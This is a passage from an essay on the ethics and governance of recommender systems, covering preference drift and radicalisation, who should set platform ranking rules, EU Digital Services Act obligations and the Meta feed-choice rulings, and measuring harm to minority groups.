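### A user drifting towards contempt

Suppose a man starts by watching local crime reports. The service recommends more of them, then angry commentary, and after eight months a third of what he watches presents Roma people as born thieves. When he joined, he said in a survey that Roma deserve the same respect as anyone else, but now he disagrees. May the company try to change his mind back?

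There is a strong case that the service may try to reduce this man's contempt for his Roma neighbours. They will suffer from it, and the service probably helped to cause it. Someone who has led another person astray has some duty to put that right. The case against is that being right about the Roma doesn't give a designer authority over his mind. The company may also have misread him, since a journalist who studies racist videos would leave a similar viewing history.

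Carroll and colleagues compared eight goals that a system could pursue when people's preferences change, and found problems with all of them. Judging everything by a person's final preferences, for example, rewards the system for changing them. The most cautious goal allows influence only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no system at all. Suppose recommendations led a man to feel contempt for Roma. This test would have forbidden those recommendations, because his earlier self would have objected to them. But it also forbids helping him lose his contempt, because his present self would object, even though his earlier self would welcome the help. The test is therefore better suited to preventing such a change than to undoing it. It also can't be the only test, because it considers only the man's own views and not those of the Roma.

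The company may stop recommending the videos, since its common rule against content that degrades a group already requires this. Doing so may change his mind, but the rule is justified even if it doesn't. The company may also tell him that his feed has narrowed and offer to restore the earlier mix. It may recommend accurate crime figures, or a film in which Roma describe their own lives, as long as it doesn't disguise its reasons. It shouldn't secretly test thousands of video sequences on men like him and keep whichever reduces their contempt the most, because that would treat his judgement as an obstacle.

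A consequentialist will answer that preventing even one assault would justify the secret sequence, despite his right not to have his thinking managed. That argument is hard to dismiss when violence is near and nothing else would prevent it. But a video service will rarely know that both are true, and nobody has shown that such a sequence would work. Even moving hostile posts up or down users' feeds on X changed their feelings towards the opposing party only slightly.

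A company may openly try to change a user's convictions if the user has asked for help, as a man ashamed of his anger might, or if the service has that declared purpose, as an anti-racism charity's channel does. It should not treat a gradual change in convictions as a fault in itself. If a religious mother's son slowly loses his faith, she will grieve, but he wrongs nobody, and the company should not try to steer him back.

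### Measuring drift and limiting it

To find out whether its ranking changes people's convictions, a service needs a comparison group that never gets that ranking. It should assign new users to the group at random from their first day, with their consent, because the X experiment suggests that a service can miss an algorithm's effects if it only switches the algorithm off later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.12 standard deviations, it needs about 1,100 people in each group, or about 9,800 for a shift of 0.04.

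Everyone in both groups should answer the same questions when they join and every six months after that:

- what they think is right or wrong in a few disputed cases
- how many other users they think agree with them
- how they feel about groups they don't belong to

The service can compare people's guesses about other users with what those users say. If people with the ordinary ranking guess that 60% of secular users despise religion, people in the comparison group guess 35%, and the true figure is 20%, the ranking is giving people a false picture of secular users. The service should also check how many people in each group have stopped answering, since those who changed most may have left.

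Viewing logs can provide an earlier warning. *MEMOIR* (2026) measures drift by how much a person's mix of categories changes between periods, how much their average rating varies, and what share of items are new to them. It found that Amazon reviewers' preferences normally changed over time, so a change alone is no cause for alarm. A team should look into changes that are larger under its ranking than in the comparison group, or that lead many different people to the same preferences.

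A service should also test whether users can get out of a filter bubble. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) uses simulated users to measure this on film and book data. A simpler check is to have a test account watch bullfights for three months, then skip every one, and count the days until their share of the feed has halved. If that takes two days, someone who watched out of curiosity won't be stuck with bullfights, but if it takes two months, the service needs to give recent behaviour more weight or offer a button that clears the history.

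Showing people what the system has inferred about them also helps, within limits. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026) built a news recommender that showed readers their inferred political interests and let them adjust the mix. Readers became more aware that they were in a bubble, but what they chose to read still depended on their preferences. Some people will decide that they like a narrow feed, and a service that respects their convictions has to let most of them keep it.

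## Who should set the common rules, and how to check the results

Even a service that lets people keep a narrow feed has rules that nobody can switch off, such as the one against promoting cruelty for fun. The parent, the liberal and the vegan would each trust different people to write those rules.

### The company, or a vote of its users

On most services, the company sets the common rules. When X's owner announced in October 2026 that likes and replies would count for less, nobody outside the company had to agree. There is a fair case for this, since users accepted the company's terms and can leave, and its engineers know how a new rule will affect the rest of the ranking. But a minority's convictions count for little unless they affect revenue. A rule that drives away a religious group making up 1% of users but brings in 3% more viewers still leaves the company better off financially.

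In December 2012, Facebook let its users vote on new policies, including a plan to end such votes. About 669,000 people took part, and 88% of them voted against the changes. The result would have bound Facebook only if 30% of active users, roughly 300 million people, had voted, so the company went ahead and abolished the votes.

A vote gives every user an equal say, but the same 10% can lose every time. When turnout is low, a small group can instead decide the rule for everyone. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users oppose animal farming, and half of them vote on a rule about farming films. If only 2% of the other 900 users vote, the opponents win by 50 votes to 18.

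### Elected lawmakers

Lawmakers have a stronger claim to set rules for a whole country, because voters can remove them and courts can review what they pass. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) mostly regulates procedure, such as what platforms must disclose.

When lawmakers regulate content, a majority can seriously harm a minority. In 2021 Hungary's parliament banned showing material that portrays homosexuality to anyone under 18, which would cover the cartoon about a girl with two mothers. The parent might welcome such a law but object if a different majority decided that some sermons were unfit for children.

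### Randomly chosen citizens' panels

The members of a citizens' panel are chosen at random, much like jurors, and they learn about a question and discuss it before they answer. They don't have to keep customers or win elections, but nobody can vote them out if they decide badly.

Meta held its largest panel with Stanford University in December 2022. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab* reports that more than 6,300 social media users from 32 countries spent a weekend discussing bullying in the metaverse, a set of virtual-reality worlds. The main question was what a platform should do about private, members-only spaces. Participants considered arguments for and against 56 proposals, talked in small groups and questioned experts who disagreed with each other. A control group of similar size answered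 the same questionnaires without discussion.

The table shows how support changed for some of the proposals about private spaces with repeated bullying.

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Warn users when they enter | 76% | 85% |
| Make the creators take a course in moderation | 67% | 78% |
| Make the space less visible | 53% | 63% |
| Ban the creators from making more private spaces | 38% | 45% |
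| Remove the space | 39% | 43% |

Making a space less visible is the closest of these to a ranking rule, and most participants preferred it to removal.

Meta says the forum played a direct role in one product change, which gave people who create public worlds a tool called "mute assist" that uses automatic speech detection. That is a modest result for an exercise mainly about private spaces, and Meta's overview of its forums lists no other change. Of the participants, 79% had said they were confident that Meta would take the results seriously. A company that chooses the questions can leave out its most profitable decisions. Meta's later forums, with between 503 and 1,545 people, dealt with chatbots and AI agents, and none of those it lists was about feed ranking.

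Discussion can bring people's views closer together. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports that in Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, the views of people who had used ChatGPT and people who hadn't generally converged. They may have learned from each other, but someone who is alone in her view may also give way just because she is outnumbered. If 10% of the public opposes animal farming, about 35% of randomly formed groups of ten will include no opponents, and another 39% only one.

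The organisers can reduce this problem by inviting extra people from minorities that a rule affects, putting at least two of them in the same group and reporting their answers separately. They should also ask an expert to represent the interests of those who can't attend, such as the bull.

### Communities and outside rankings

Reddit leaves many rules to its forums, where volunteer moderators decide what members may post. People who join a vegan forum have accepted its rules much more clearly than people who join Reddit as a whole, and those who dislike the rules can start another forum. But a gay teenager in a forum run by his church may have nowhere else to talk to his friends. The forums' power also depends on the company. When thousands of forums closed in June 2023 to protest new fees for third-party apps, Reddit threatened to replace moderators who refused to reopen them.

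A service can also let users choose a ranking made by somebody else. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues proposed this in 2020 and called it "middleware", meaning software that sits between a platform and its users. Bluesky works partly this way, since anyone can publish a feed there, and MySky is one result. On the video service, the parent could choose a ranking made by her church and the vegan could choose one made by an animal charity, without needing each other's approval.

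Outside rankings suit minorities well if they are large enough to support a provider. Suppose a good ranking costs €10,000 a month to run. That is ten cents per user with 100,000 users, but €10 per user with 1,000. The service can also infer something about a user's religion if they choose a church's ranking. And the vegan's objection to bullfights in other people's feeds remains, so a service that offers outside rankings needs fewer common rules but still needs some.

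### Giving each body a different job

A service can divide the decisions among these bodies. The law should set minimum requirements, such as protection for children, and guarantee that people can leave or change their settings. Users, communities and outside providers can decide anything that can differ between users without serious harm to others. The company can draft the remaining common rules, because it has to make them work, and it should answer for them publicly.

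For the two or three most disputed rules, the company should convene a panel before it decides. It should promise in advance to adopt the panel's advice or publish a reply within, say, 60 days. Without that promise, it could simply ignore the advice. An independent body should choose the members and let them add questions. A user vote can still show how many people object, but it shouldn't decide whether a minority loses a protection.

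A libertarian will object that a panel of strangers has no more right to rule on films than the company's owner does, and that competition between services would work better. This objection is persuasive only where people can easily switch services.

### What EU law requires

Article 27 of the DSA covers platforms that publish users' material, with an exemption for small companies. It probably doesn't cover a streaming service that shows only films it has licensed. Platforms must explain their recommender's main parameters in their terms, in plain language, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. According to the law firm Freshfields, they need not list every parameter or reveal the weights. A platform might therefore have to explain that replies count more than likes, but not that their weights are 13.5 and 0.5.

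If a platform offers several rankings, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the app where the ranking appears. Article 38 requires very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer an option without profiling for each of their recommenders. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to assess someone's interests, behaviour or other characteristics.

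### How courts and regulators have applied it

The most detailed ruling on these duties comes from the Netherlands. In 2025 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram switched users who had chosen a feed without profiling back to the profiled feed when they opened another section or restarted the app. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had breached Articles 27 and 38. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) explains that the court did not accept that users deliberately undo their choice by moving around the app, and thought that having to choose repeatedly wears people down.

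The court ordered Meta to remember the choice and make it easy to find, or pay €100,000 a day up to €5 million. Meta argued that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should end after the Dutch election that month. The appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the original ruling, but around 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

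The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Judgment of the multi-member civil chamber of 10 March 2026* upheld the orders and raised the limit on penalties to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days instead of 50. The judges refused Bits of Freedom's request for a €100 million limit. They also rejected its complaint about the small downward arrow that opens Instagram's feed menu, because they thought users would recognise it.

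Both rulings were interim. On appeal, Meta dropped its challenge to the finding of a breach, but it plans to contest the finding in full proceedings. It has also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. In August, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported, after months of testing, that Meta now seemed to be complying with all the orders.

According to EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA*, Meta changed its apps only for users in the Netherlands. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, supervises Meta because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin. The regulator's *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026) announced on 5 May that it would examine whether Facebook and Instagram make the feed that isn't based on profiling hard to reach or manipulate people away from it. It can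 fine Meta up to 6% of its turnover. Meta denied any breach, according to the Irish Examiner's *Coimisiún na Meán launches investigations into Meta over ‘dark patterns’*.

The European Commission has concentrated on harm to users' health. On 10 July 2026 it issued preliminary findings against Meta over the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook, including their highly personalised recommenders (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). On 6 November it made a preliminary finding against TikTok, whose "For You" feed can show someone who watches videos about sadness or body image more and more of them. Officials called this the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, 2026).

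Neither finding is final. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), by the German campaign group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, counted five preliminary findings against TikTok and no far-reaching consequences so far.

### A choice about profiling, not about values

Articles 27 and 38 let users refuse profiling, but not choose the values behind a ranking. If the vegan turns profiling off, he may see posts from the accounts he follows in date order, including his brother's post about steak, or he may see whatever is popular in his country. A platform could comply with Article 38 even if its unprofiled feed promoted bullfights to everyone. Article 27 would require the platform to explain its criteria, but not to show that people who reject those criteria have any reason to accept them.

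The practical effect of the rules is also uncertain. Fabbri notes that the Commission has issued no official interpretation of how platforms should offer the choice, and asks whether people will use the controls. In August 2025 the Commission was looking for outside experts to help it find out how often people use them.

### Averages can hide a loss

A service that follows the law and consults a panel may still adopt a rule that works badly for some users. Suppose the video service changes the rule for its shared front page, and users rate their satisfaction from 0 to 100.

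| Group | Share of users | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80% | 70 | 76 | +6 |
| Minority | 20% | 65 | 50 | −15 |
| Everyone | 100% | 69 | 70.8 | +1.8 |

The average after the change is 0.8 × 76 + 0.2 × 50 = 70.8, so a team that looks only at the bottom row will see an improvement and miss the minority's 15-point loss.

A utilitarian might still approve, because in every 100 users, 80 gain six points each and 20 lose 15 each, for a total gain of 480 points against a loss of 300. That argument is reasonable for a single change if a point means the same for everyone. But a service makes hundreds of changes, and if it judges each one by the average, the same people may lose out in most of them. Also, while the majority gains slightly funnier comedies, a user who drops to 50 may become less able to fulfil what she considers a duty, such as keeping blasphemy away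 from her children.

Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, argue that teams should assess recommendations separately for each group with a stake in them, including people who never use the system. In one of their examples, a recommender suggests children's books to teachers, and the choice affects the children and their parents.

### Forming groups without recording beliefs

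To calculate the minority's score, the service has to know who belongs to it, but it should avoid keeping a list of religious users. An anonymous survey solves most of the problem. The service sends a random sample of users a link that records only whether they have the old rule or the new one. Those users rate their satisfaction and say which of five disputed films the service should recommend to everyone. The service groups people by their answers about the films, which may suit the purpose better than asking about religion. It then keeps the averages, deletes the individual answers and publishes no figures for groups of fewer than 50 people.

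An anonymous survey can't follow the same people for months or compare their answers with what they watched. For that, the service can use randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. In one version, each user tells her phone whether she is religious, and the phone secretly flips a virtual coin. On heads it sends her true answer, and on tails it sends yes or no at random, so a yes proves little about any one person.

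If 20% of users are religious, three-quarters of them and a quarter of the others will send a yes, making 35% of all users. Suppose the minority in the table is religious. After the change, users who sent a yes would average about 65, and those who sent a no would average 74. Because the service knows the odds of the coin, it can calculate the true averages, which are 50 for religious users and 76 for the others.

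With this protection, the service needs roughly ten times as many respondents to measure the minority's score as precisely, if scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points. The phone has to keep sending its first answer, because a new coin flip every month would gradually reveal the truth. The service should still ask for explicit consent, since it is attaching an answer about religion to an account, even if that answer may be false.

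### What to measure besides satisfaction

Satisfaction scores can rise because unhappy people have left. Suppose 100 people in the minority average 50 points, and 30 of them score only 20. If those 30 leave, the average for the rest is about 63, and the change now looks nearly harmless. So the team should count departures in the whole service under each version of the rule, and ask people who leave why they did. It should also measure:

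- how many people in each group accept the rule as one for everybody, even if they would have preferred another
- how many score below 30, since a group's average can hide a few people who are miserable
- how often recommendations break a user's own filter, which her phone can count without sending the filter to the company
- how often people search for things the service has stopped recommending
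- what happens to people who make or appear in the films, such as a small religious publisher that loses half its viewers

These measures can conflict. The parent may be less satisfied after the service shortens its list of comedies but find the new rule more acceptable. The team should report the two results separately, because any formula for combining them into one score would hide another judgement about values.

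### When to reverse a change

The team should decide what would make it reverse a change before it sees the results, so that an apparent success doesn't influence the decision. It can apply the new rule to a random half of users and keep the old one for the rest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point loss in the minority, the team needs about 250 minority members under each rule, again assuming a standard deviation of 20. In a random sample, that means about 1,250 users under each rule.

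A reasonable plan has three parts:

1. If the change exposes children to serious harm or puts anyone in danger, the service reverses it at once, without waiting for statistical proof.
2. If any group loses more than five points, the team repeats the measurement on new people. If the loss appears again, the service reverses the change or finds a version that avoids it.
3. If the loss is the price of protecting somebody else, the service may keep the rule, but it has to publish that reason.

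The second measurement matters because a team that checks many groups will find some losses by chance. With 20 independent groups and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

The third part is necessary because some losses don't count against a rule. If a service stops recommending videos that call Jews vermin, people who enjoy those videos will be less satisfied, but the service shouldn't bring the videos back for their sake. This exception is the easiest to abuse, since a company can describe almost any rule as protection. Someone outside the team that designed the rule should check whom it protects and whether a milder rule would protect them equally well.

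### Appeals and published reasons

A user may object that the service has misapplied a rule or that the rule itself is wrong. The DSA mainly helps with the first objection. Under Articles 17, 20 and 21, a platform that removes or demotes a user's post for breaking its terms has to give reasons, handle complaints free of charge and let the user go to an independent dispute body, although that body's decisions don't bind the platform. The maker of a slaughterhouse film could use these procedures to argue that the film doesn't glorify cruelty. A vegan who thinks the rules on cruelty are too weak has no comparable way to challenge them.

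The video service can create a way for users to appeal common rules. It could review any common rule when 500 users ask, a fixed number that a small group can reach, unlike Facebook's 30% threshold. People who didn't write the rule should hear the case, and some of them should share the objectors' outlook. If the objectors lose, they should be able to try again after two years, or sooner if they have new evidence.

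For each disputed rule, the company should publish who made it, which value took priority, the best argument against it, how the rule affected each group and what would change the decision. For example, the company might write that it recommends the sex-education series to fifteen-year-olds because it puts their access to health information above parents' wish to decide when their children learn about sex, and that three-quarters of religious users disagree. A parent could then dispute the health claim, propose a later age or ask why she wasn't consulted. The company can keep exact cut-offs private if publishers would use them to game the ranking, as long as it shows them to an independent auditor.

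Some users will read all of this and still think the rule is wrong. The service should let them keep their own filters, campaign against the rule on the service itself, and take their data with them if they leave. A parent who stays because her children's friends are there is only putting up with the rule, and the company should count her as an opponent when it next reviews the rule.
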